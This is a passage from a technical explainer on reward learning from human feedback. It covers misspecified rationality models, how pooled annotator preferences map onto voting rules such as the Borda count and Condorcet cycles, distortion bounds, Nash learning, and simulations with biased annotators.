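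The size of the mistake doesn't matter, because larger rewards can make up for a smaller error in the rate. If the learner in the detour example assumes a rate of 0.89 instead of 0.8, rewards of −178 for the first leg and 200 for the second again make the detour worth 0 at the learner's rate and 2 at the real rate of 0.9.

Skalse and Abate also studied small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that a person choosing between two options picks the first 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than the second's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower. A bias of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. They prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, so no guarantee below a distance of 1 is possible. Considering only rewards of a certain overall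 size doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also start with a bad case. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her true reward favours low numbers, but she greatly overrates numbers extremely close to 1. That interval is so narrow that she rarely picks a number in it, so her behaviour is almost indistinguishable from the Boltzmann model. Yet the numbers in it have the highest probability density. If the data consist of a single choice, the number 1, the learner infers that she likes high numbers.

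Hong and colleagues prove that a small quirk in a person's behaviour can badly distort the reward inferred from it, for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set. Her behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model, and every recorded action can be her most probable one, while the squared error in the reward still exceeds half of the largest error possible. But the quirk must occur at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

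Their other theorem describes the reward by a list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and bounds the error on average over data sets:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Hong and colleagues compute it only at the true reward and average it over the situations the person actually encounters. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which they place on both the actual and the assumed behaviour. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

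The bound is fairly easy to explain when data is plentiful. The learner picks the parameters that give the data the highest average log-probability. At the true parameters, the wrong model's average log-probability is below that of the person's real probabilities by exactly the divergence. No model can beat the real probabilities on average, so moving away from the true parameters can raise the model's average by at most the divergence. On a curve with curvature c, a point at distance d from the peak is at least (c/2)d² below it, so the squared distance from the true parameters to the learner's is at most 2/c times the divergence. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, a typical error of about 0.2. If c is 0.05, the limit rises to 0.4.

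Log-concavity requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again as θ keeps rising. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. The value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and going up is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A learner that doesn't know θ and sees the person go up can't tell whether θ is low or high, and its log-probability curve has two peaks.

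The bound applies directly to the dispute over discount rates. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate, and they prove a similar bound for errors in the dynamics. But the bound is very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, an assumed rate of 0.98 and an actual rate of 0.97, the limit on the divergence is 500, which is too large to be useful. Their experiments are more informative about the size of the error.

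They used three small gridworlds, each with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava in between. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the simulated person either underestimated this or cared too little about later rewards. When her behaviour diverged only slightly from the assumed model, the inferred reward was only slightly off, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or hadn't finished learning the game.

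Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these games and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they mixed more of this policy into the learner's assumed model, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank. This is encouraging, but the model was moving straight towards the policy that had generated the data, and researchers doing real modelling work have no such policy to aim at.

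Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error. This distance can be huge between a reward and ten times that reward, which rank all policies identically, and it is tiny between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and point out that the theorem needs a single best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have.

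The theorems don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible true reward and every learned reward that fits, so one bad pair breaks it. Hong and colleagues average over data sets for one true reward, and their conditions exclude the bad pairs. In the detour example, the learner can lower the reward for the first leg and raise it for the second indefinitely without changing the behaviour it predicts. The log-probability is flat in that direction, so no positive c exists. In the gridworld and Lunar Lander tests, the only unknown was the value of one goal or the position of one pad, so the learner had a single number to adjust and couldn't introduce shaping.

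How much to worry therefore depends on how freely the learned reward can vary. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, and that some of the negative results might not hold for a restricted set of rewards that still contained the true one. A large neural network is close to the unrestricted case. Training may rarely lead it to rewards as contrived as 200 and −178, but nobody has proved that it won't. The case of the near-indifferent person is less worrying than it seems. Reversing her reward gives the maximum distance of 1, because Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of a reward, but the mistake does her little harm if she hardly cares which option she gets.

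### From demonstrations to comparisons

Most of these proofs concern demonstrations, in which the learner observes a person's actions, whereas RLHF annotators mostly compare finished outputs. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies unchanged to comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry example showed. Skalse and Abate's framework covers any data that depend on a reward function, including comparisons, but their results for particular models don't automatically apply to comparisons.

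When annotators compare whole answers to a prompt, the problems with discounting and dynamics disappear, because the reward belongs to the complete answer and nothing happens afterwards. The form of the preference model still matters. Suppose the annotators' choices fit Bradley–Terry perfectly with some set of scores other than the true rewards, and the better answer in each pair wins more than half the time. Then the scores must rank the answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer to each prompt is the best one, which satisfies the weaker standard.

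The stronger standard allows β to be wrong, but only by the same factor for every prompt. If annotators judge haikus carefully and contracts carelessly, the learned reward gaps between contracts will be too small. A policy that writes slightly better haikus and much worse contracts may then look like an improvement.

When annotators compare clips of a robot or a game, the result depends on which rewards the comparisons can distinguish. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for both demonstrations and comparisons. Boltzmann demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, or by shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action, but comparisons of short clips can if annotators judge each clip by the reward collected in it. Comparing a clip of the walk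 to the friend's house with one of the walk straight home would soon expose a reward of −16. An annotator who sees where each step on the slippery grid landed can rate straight and diagonal landings separately.

Comparisons of complete journeys lose part of this advantage, because shaping cancels out when every journey starts and ends in the same place. An annotator who judges by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available, wouldn't react to shaping at all.

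The reasoning behind Hong and colleagues' bound also applies when the action is a choice between two answers. They require enough curvature for each action separately. One comparison can't provide that when the reward has several parameters, because it tests only one combination of them. But the reasoning requires the curvature only on average, so a varied set of comparisons can provide it, at least if the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the reward is a neural network, the curve may have more than one peak.

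Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing A. The curvature falls from 0.25 for an even choice to about 0.007 at a gap of 5, which raises the multiplier 2/c from 8 to about 300. Small departures from the formula can therefore distort the reward much more when most comparisons are easy.

Skalse and Abate's results also require that the assumed model could have produced the data. Demonstrations meet this requirement easily, because the Boltzmann model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. Bradley–Terry is far more restrictive. If annotators' choices fit no set of scores, training finds the scores with the lowest loss, and these depend partly on which pairs the developer showed.

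## Proofs about fitting one reward to many people

Pooled choices may not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores, even when every annotator follows the model exactly. Suppose half the annotators give answers A, B and C rewards of 8, 4 and 0, and the other half give all three the same reward. With β = 1, the first half pick A over B 98% of the time and the second half do so 50% of the time, so A wins 74% of the pooled comparisons. B also beats C 74% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so A should beat C 89% of the time. The pooled figure is only 75%, because half the annotators still choose between A and C at random.

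With only two answers, the formula can fit any win rate, but the fitted reward may favour the answer with lower average utility. Suppose A's utility is 4 higher than B's for 55% of annotators and 20 lower for the other 45%. The larger group picks A 98% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A wins about 54% of comparisons. The fitted reward puts A ahead by log(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16, but B's average utility is higher by 0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 4 = 6.8.

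More data would not help. Under the formula, a gap of 4 already produces the preferred choice 98% of the time, so people who care much more, with a gap of 20, make that choice at most two percentage points more often.

The figure of 6.8 is based on the assumption that one person's 20 and another's 4 are on the same scale, although we can't use comparisons to distinguish strong feelings from careful choosing. Most of the results below assume a common scale and show problems that arise even then.

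### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following, and passing noise in their judgment. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

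They prove that standard training resolves such conflicts by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the candidate's Borda count is its total. In RLHF, the equivalent is the probability that a response beats another drawn at random from the candidate responses. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

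*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by actual average win rate. When the loss is at its minimum, changing a single response's score can't reduce it. This is true only if the response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Because all responses face the same pool of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one. Zermelo's 1929 paper already contained the key equation, though he assumed that Bradley–Terry was true.

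*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how fitting one reward to many people can go against a majority. Two annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and three annotators rank them C, A, B, so a majority of three to two prefers C to both A and B. But A beats B every time and C 40% of the time, an average of 70%, while C beats each of the others 60% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward of about 1.5, C about 1.2 and B 0, so a fully optimised policy always writes A.

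This isn't obviously a mistake, since two of the five annotators put C last and none put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable over those preferred by a narrow majority, and mention the common complaint that it rewards bland answers.

The example's dependence on B is harder to defend. Every annotator ranks B directly below A, as they might if B were a slightly clumsy paraphrase of A. Without B, C would beat A by three votes to two, but adding B reverses the result by giving A a series of easy wins. Near-copies can therefore help an answer in pairwise data, whereas Xu and colleagues found that they hurt an answer in a four-way choice by splitting its vote. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust to near-copies. They also report a corrected loss that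 gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. The correction depends on a measure of similarity between answers, which the developer has to choose.

The annotators who prefer C also have a reason to lie. If all three claim to rank the answers C, B, A, then A's average win rate drops to 40%, B's is 50%, and C's is 60%, so C wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this incentive from the Borda count.

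Combining annotators' labels before training can change which response wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority label for each pair. Fitting then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, a different voting rule called Copeland's. In the example, C beats two responses and A beats one, so C now wins with the same five opinions.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

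Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative keeps the comparisons but has the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss for a record in which the annotator chose A over B is

−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If annotators disagree about a response in ways the text can't explain, training can fit their choices by widening its distribution. A second version, the categorical one, divides the range of scores into evenly spaced values and gives each a probability. This lets a response have two separate humps, for instance one from each of two groups.

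The first test of the method used synthetic data, in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. An option of 0.8 or more had a utility of either twice its number or 0, depending on a hidden fair coin toss. Standard fitting matched the Borda count rather than the average utility, as the theorem predicts. The new models gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

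Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless response in the other. Pooling the halves hides which criterion an annotator used. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one, and the researchers counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher.

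A standard reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response 52% of the time. Training only on the harmlessness data cut this rate to 4%, but left the model at chance in judging helpfulness. Training on the pooled data gave a rate of 25%. The distributional models detected more influence from hidden context in the pooled data. The version with a mean and standard deviation attributed 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores to the response itself, rather than to hidden context, when trained on the separate datasets, and 0.53 when trained on the pooled data.

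The distributional models detected the conflict, but they were safer only with a cautious decision rule, which ranks each response by the score at the bottom 1% of its distribution. When responses were ranked by average score, these models preferred harmful responses slightly more often than the standard model did, 31% and 32% of the time. The cautious rule lowered the rate to 20% for the mean-and-deviation model and 13% for the categorical one, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed within about two points of the standard model's 68%.

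This is a good result, but the hidden context was two sets of instructions, and the researchers knew that one should have a veto on jailbreak prompts. When the hidden context is *who* is judging, the same rule would let a small group veto any answer it dislikes. The experiment also tested only how reward models rank ready-made responses and did not use those models to train a chatbot. The method does not recover how strongly people feel from a single pair. Given only the 54% in the earlier example, the mean-and-deviation version would still give A the higher mean.

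### Majority cycles

Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

- Annotator 1: A, then B, then C
- Annotator 2: B, then C, then A
- Annotator 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. The cycle remains even if annotators occasionally make mistakes. For example, if each annotator assigns rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the answers, from favorite to least favorite, and chooses by Bradley–Terry with β = 1, each majority falls from 67% to 66%.

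Liu and colleagues study when a reward function can represent majority preferences. They require only that a response that beats another by majority vote gets the higher reward, so their result covers Thurstone's model and every other formula in which the response with the higher reward wins more often. Assuming no exact ties, such a reward function exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle rules it out because A would need a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences rank all the responses, and a developer can assign rewards by numbering them from the bottom up.

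In this cycle every answer wins half its comparisons, so Bradley–Terry fitting gives all three the same reward. The reward model would be the same if nobody preferred any answer to another.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how common cycles are. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and if every division of annotators among those rankings is equally likely, the probability of a cycle is about 6%. For larger sets, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle is nearly certain when n is large.

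The theorem assumes at least three annotators, who each independently draw a strict ranking of all n responses. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. A more general version lets responses differ in quality by giving each one a weight. Each annotator then builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within a fixed range however many responses there are, so adding responses keeps adding near-ties.

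The general version is weaker evidence about populations than it seems. Under that ranking procedure, the chance that a random annotator puts A above B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so an unlimited panel would show no cycles, provided that no two weights were equal. The theorem's cycles arise because a panel of fixed size ranks more and more responses until chance produces a cycle, which may consist of three poor responses that no sensible policy would write. A related result is more relevant to choosing the best answer. As responses are added, the chance that one of them beats every other by majority vote also shrinks towards zero. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

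The proofs show that cycles can break a reward model but not how often they do, and none of these numbers comes from annotators' labels. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard for cycles in real-world data, but their 6% comes from a simulation. Measuring the rate in RLHF data would require several annotators to compare all three pairs among the same three responses, so a dataset with one label per pair can't show a majority cycle.

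### When everyone agrees and the reward disagrees

If every annotator prefers one response to another, a reward model should score the preferred response higher. Voting theorists call this condition unanimity, and the Borda count satisfies it. But the Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any score, whereas a real reward model calculates scores from features that responses share. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that unanimity can fail when scores are constrained in this way. Halpern and colleagues give the proof for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features and mention a later extension to richer models. The failure affects a broad family of losses, including Bradley–Terry.

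A small example shows how it happens. Suppose responses differ only in detail and politeness, and every annotator values a unit of politeness at 1. Two-thirds also value a unit of detail at 5, while the other third value it at −5. Each annotator always picks the response they value more. The training data contain equal numbers of three kinds of pair:

- One response has two more units of detail. Two-thirds of annotators choose it.
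- One response has one more unit of detail but is one unit less polite. Two-thirds choose it, because detail matters more to them.
- One response is 0.1 units more polite, with equal detail. Everyone chooses it.

The preference rate is two-thirds in both of the first two kinds of pair, so minimizing the loss pushes their reward gaps toward the same value. But the second kind offers only half as much extra detail, so the model can make the gaps equal only by rewarding rudeness. The unanimous pairs push the politeness weight up, but only weakly, because the responses in them differ so little. The best-fitting weights are about 0.40 for detail and −0.07 for politeness, so the reward model penalizes politeness, the only trait that everyone wants.

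Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common. The failure still matters because every standard voting rule passes this test in ordinary elections. A larger reward model with more features could avoid the mistake in this example, so the result is best read as a warning that the Borda theorem describes an ideal version of training.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility is lost by ignoring how strongly people feel. They place everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person chooses by Bradley–Terry with the same β. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the example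 with the 55% and the 45%, rescaling the gaps of 4 and 20 to 0.2 and 1 makes β equal to 20. A then has an average utility of 0.11 and B of 0.45, so a method that chooses A achieves about a quarter of the average utility it could.

They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is 1.08 for β = 1 and about 10 for β = 20. The larger figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose 9% of people value answer B at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 91% value B at 0 and all other answers at 0.01. When the 91% compare B with another answer, the gap is so small that they pick the other answer only 55% of the time. The 9% always pick B. The pooled result is 50:50, and so is every comparison between two of the other answers. B's average utility is about 0.09 and that of the others about 0.009, but nothing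 in the data singles B out. If there are many answers, any method will almost always pick one that is ten times worse.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, its distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β². When the policy has to stay close to the original model, as it does in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded for any fixed β if the two responses in each pair are sampled in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank chatbots by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes, have the same weakness as RLHF without the penalty.

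*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, revisits the exponential result and defends RLHF, which its subtitle calls "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The newer paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a learned reward can be. It also focuses on the mismatch between the responses used to collect comparisons and those the model would have written before RLHF. A developer can partly control this mismatch by collecting comparisons of the model's own outputs. Doing so does not remove the lower bound for every method, which comes from the data.

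### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

If responses A and B each win half of all comparisons, everyone may be indifferent between them, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. Halpern and colleagues report proofs by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish such cases, so no training method can tell whether the population contains one type of person or two. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can always rank responses by average utility.

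Asking the same person twice can help distinguish indifference from strong preference. If annotators don't simply remember their first answer, an indifferent one who compares A and B twice gives the same answer half the time, while one with a strong preference nearly always does. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover all the types of annotator in a population, under some conditions on how their preferences are structured. Raheja and Pochhi state the requirement as rankings of three or more responses, which also link several judgments by one person. Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they care more.

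Many annotators already label hundreds of pairs, so in principle the information is available, but standard training discards it by pooling the labels without recording who made them. The conditions in the proofs assume that a person's two answers reflect the same preferences, and later evidence of unstable answers gives reason to doubt that this always holds.

### Nash learning from human feedback

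Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that uses no reward function. It trains a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. This model is more general than Bradley–Terry because its estimates don't have to fit any set of scores, so it can represent a cycle of preferences.

A policy still needs a goal. Nash learning lets two policies compete. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates who wins. The win rate of policy π against policy π′ is the average of that probability over the responses they write, and training looks for the policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible:

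choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. A policy wins 50% of the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a higher win rate. The equilibrium policy guarantees 50% against any opponent.

In the three-annotator cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Let the policy write the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always writes A, it ties when it writes A, wins with probability 1/3 when it writes B, and wins with probability 2/3 when it writes C. Its win rate is

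a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3

This is at least 1/2 only if c is at least as large as b. Against an opponent that always writes B, a must be at least as large as c, and against one that always writes C, b must be at least as large as a. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the policy writes each answer a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose two times out of three to one that always wrote C.

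RLHF gives the three answers equal rewards, so it leaves their proportions as they were in the original model. If that model wrote A 90% of the time, the trained one would too. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, a small sampling error in the rewards could make the policy write only one of the answers.

When one response beats every other by majority vote, the unpenalised Nash policy always writes that response. In the five-annotator example, it writes C, while RLHF writes A. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and Nash learning give the same answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion is about β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The guarantee still holds when the policy's drift from the original model is limited, for any original model and any way of sampling pairs.

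There are far too many possible responses to solve the game directly, so developers train the policy by having it play against versions of itself, with a penalty on each player for drifting from the original model. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that algorithms for games generally keep a separate copy of each player, which takes a lot of computing resources when a player has billions of parameters. One policy is enough here because one side's win is always the other's loss. Using a preference model also takes more computation, since comparing every pair of ten candidate responses takes 45 calls, or 90 if the developer checks both orders, while scoring the ten with a reward model takes ten calls.

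The larger objection is that Nash learning accounts for the strength of people's preferences little better than RLHF does. In the example with the 55% and the 45%, A wins 54% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always writes A. Even the optimal guarantee of β/2 is a factor of 10 when β is 20. Nash learning also doesn't reliably protect minorities, because the policy mixes answers only when no response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues stress that mixing preserves a range of opinion, but in one of their own examples a response wins its three contests with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote, and the equilibrium policy always writes that response.

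Horwitz and colleagues object that Nash learning averages win rates, so a response that some people love and others hate can look the same as one that most people find acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, and report that this improves safety without significantly lowering the overall win rate. Halpern and colleagues note another problem, which is that near-copies of a response can affect the equilibrium, even though exact duplicates don't.

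### The case for keeping one reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a result in favour of ordinary reward models. Suppose that each response has an average utility, and that individual annotators' utilities differ from it by amounts that are independent and identically distributed across responses. Then, under a mild condition on that distribution, standard training ranks the responses by average utility. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't distort the ranking, but the ranking can go wrong when some responses divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant advice does. The assumption seems reasonable for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, but it poorly describes how annotators differ about abortion.

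Average utility is not clearly a better target in every case. Choosing B for the sake of the 45% gives people more influence the more strongly they feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The theorems here also don't settle the moral question of whether anyone should add up different people's preferences at all.

A single reward also has practical advantages. It takes little compute, it can pick the best of several drafts, and a developer can inspect what it scores highly. Replacing it with Nash learning would help with cycles and give better worst-case guarantees, though these proofs don't show how common cycles are among annotators. The change would do little for the group whose strong preferences are lost in a 54% majority.

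For that group, better data would help more than a better formula. If a developer knows which instructions an annotator followed, or which group of users the annotator belongs to, the reward model can take this otherwise hidden context as an input, or the developer can train separate rewards and decide openly how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues describe several such methods, including rewards for clusters of annotators and rewards adapted to each user, though they also relay the concern that a fully personalised system would mostly confirm what its users already think. These methods still fit one reward function to each group or person, so they assume that a stable reward exists, though not that everyone shares it.

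## Simulated annotators with known errors

The proofs show what can go wrong when a learner assumes the wrong model of a person, but mostly don't show how much goes wrong in a typical case. To measure that, researchers replace the person with a program. They specify a true reward function and a rule for how the program acts or judges, with a chosen error built into the rule. They then run a reward learner on the resulting behaviour and compare the learned reward with the true one.

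Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for not using real people. Experimenters can't assign someone a bias, because people have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered. They also can't look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. In a simulation, researchers can change only the bias, so if the learned reward gets worse, the bias caused it, and the difference measures the size of the effect. But the researchers invented the bias, so the result isn't evidence that people have it.

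*B-Pref* applies this design to comparisons of clips. Its ideal annotator always prefers the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Each of five others departs from the ideal in one way:

- choosing by Bradley–Terry with β = 1
- giving the wrong answer 10% of the time
- skipping pairs in which both clips are poor
- calling close pairs equal
- favouring the end of the clip, so that each moment counts 10% less than the next

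Two standard algorithms did fairly well with the annotators who skipped pairs or declared ties. On a hard task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, these annotators were more useful than the ideal one. The algorithms often did badly with the two annotators who gave wrong answers at random.

### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Chan and colleagues start from the formula for a perfectly rational planner, called the Bellman update:

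value of a state = maximum over actions of the average of [ reward + γ × value of the next state ]

Here γ is the discount factor. Each bias alters one part of the formula. A noisy person replaces the maximum with a Boltzmann choice, and an overconfident one uses the wrong probabilities in the average. A loss-averse person distorts the reward, and a myopic one lowers γ or looks only a few steps ahead.

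The researchers simulated such people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. A learner that knew the exact bias watched up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to give each reward function a probability. Every bias except the distortion of gains and losses had some strength at which the learner learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one, which the researchers had not expected.

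In their gridworld, a person walks on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards. Each step goes where she aims 80% of the time and to one side otherwise, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person takes a detour around the holes to the far reward in both cases, so her path reveals nothing about the near one. A myopic person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the near reward only if it is worth 1. A learner that correctly models her as myopic can therefore use her path to tell the two cases apart.

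A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers from the same behaviour that the near reward is worth nearly as much as the far one, because a Boltzmann-rational person would settle for the near reward only in that case. The person actually settled for it because the far reward lay beyond her planning horizon.

Noise can also be informative, since a Boltzmann chooser's mistakes reveal the size of a reward gap.

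In the random environments, assuming the Boltzmann model for everyone harmed learning far more than the biases did when the learner knew about them. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities. The assumed β of 10 treats most actions as strong evidence, so a series of misread actions can leave the learner almost certain of a wrong answer.

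Part of the harm may therefore come from the high β rather than the Boltzmann form. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports, from simulations and a user study, that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage reward learning. It also reports that fitting β to data helps even when people have systematic biases. Hong and colleagues' bound does not help here, because strongly myopic behaviour is far from the Boltzmann model.

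Chan and colleagues also found that a learner with a rough model of the bias often beat one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true of a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength, and of one that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person had to choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the flashy packet is better by 2 or worse by 2. With β = 1, a shopper who saw both packets would buy the flashy one 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. The learner therefore puts the odds that she prefers the flashy packet at about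 7 to 1. But a shopper who saw only that packet would have bought it in either case, so her purchase is not evidence of which packet she prefers.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across grids with patches of lava. They varied which paths the people could choose from and which ones the learner assumed were available. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake in the learner's assumption, because the learner's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change the policy.

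Some mistakes cancelled out on average. If the person would choose the same path from her real options as from the assumed ones, swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The expected loss is therefore zero if each arrangement is as likely as its reverse.

The worst losses came when the best path was among the assumed options but not the real ones, and the person also had options the learner didn't know about. These losses were sometimes about ten times the largest losses in the most similar cases. In the extreme, the learner treats the person's choice as the worst one possible for her true reward, and infers the opposite of what she wants.

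In a more realistic example, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the square marked "goal", because people often take the word to mean the end. This left her with a long path through lava. The learner assumed that she had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava altogether. The resulting policy lost 0.67 in reward, compared with the 2 that the goal square was worth.

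In RLHF, both answers are on the screen, which removes much of this problem. But an annotator, like the shopper, may still overlook what makes one answer better.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner could try to infer a person's bias instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't separate a bias from a reward from behaviour alone, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward in some of those tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

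Their learner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. In the version with known rewards, the researchers first trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations to learn how the person plans. They then froze the network and, for 1,000 new tasks, adjusted the reward until the predicted behaviour matched the person's. In the other version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

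They tested both versions on 12 simulated people and measured how much of the maximum reward a robot could collect by following the inferred reward. On average, the version with known rewards reached 90% and the version without them 86%. The same network reached 80% if it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67% if it assumed perfect rationality. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, the second version fell to 3%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

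The researchers were still pessimistic, because neural networks plan only approximately. For a perfectly rational person, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%, a gain they thought was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. But their other results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner assumed near-optimal behaviour, and once the simulated people made random mistakes, its score ranged from 9% to 92%, while the network trained on known rewards stayed between 79% and 99%. An exact planner that made a sensible allowance for random mistakes might have beaten both, but they didn't test one.

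### A separate β for each comparison

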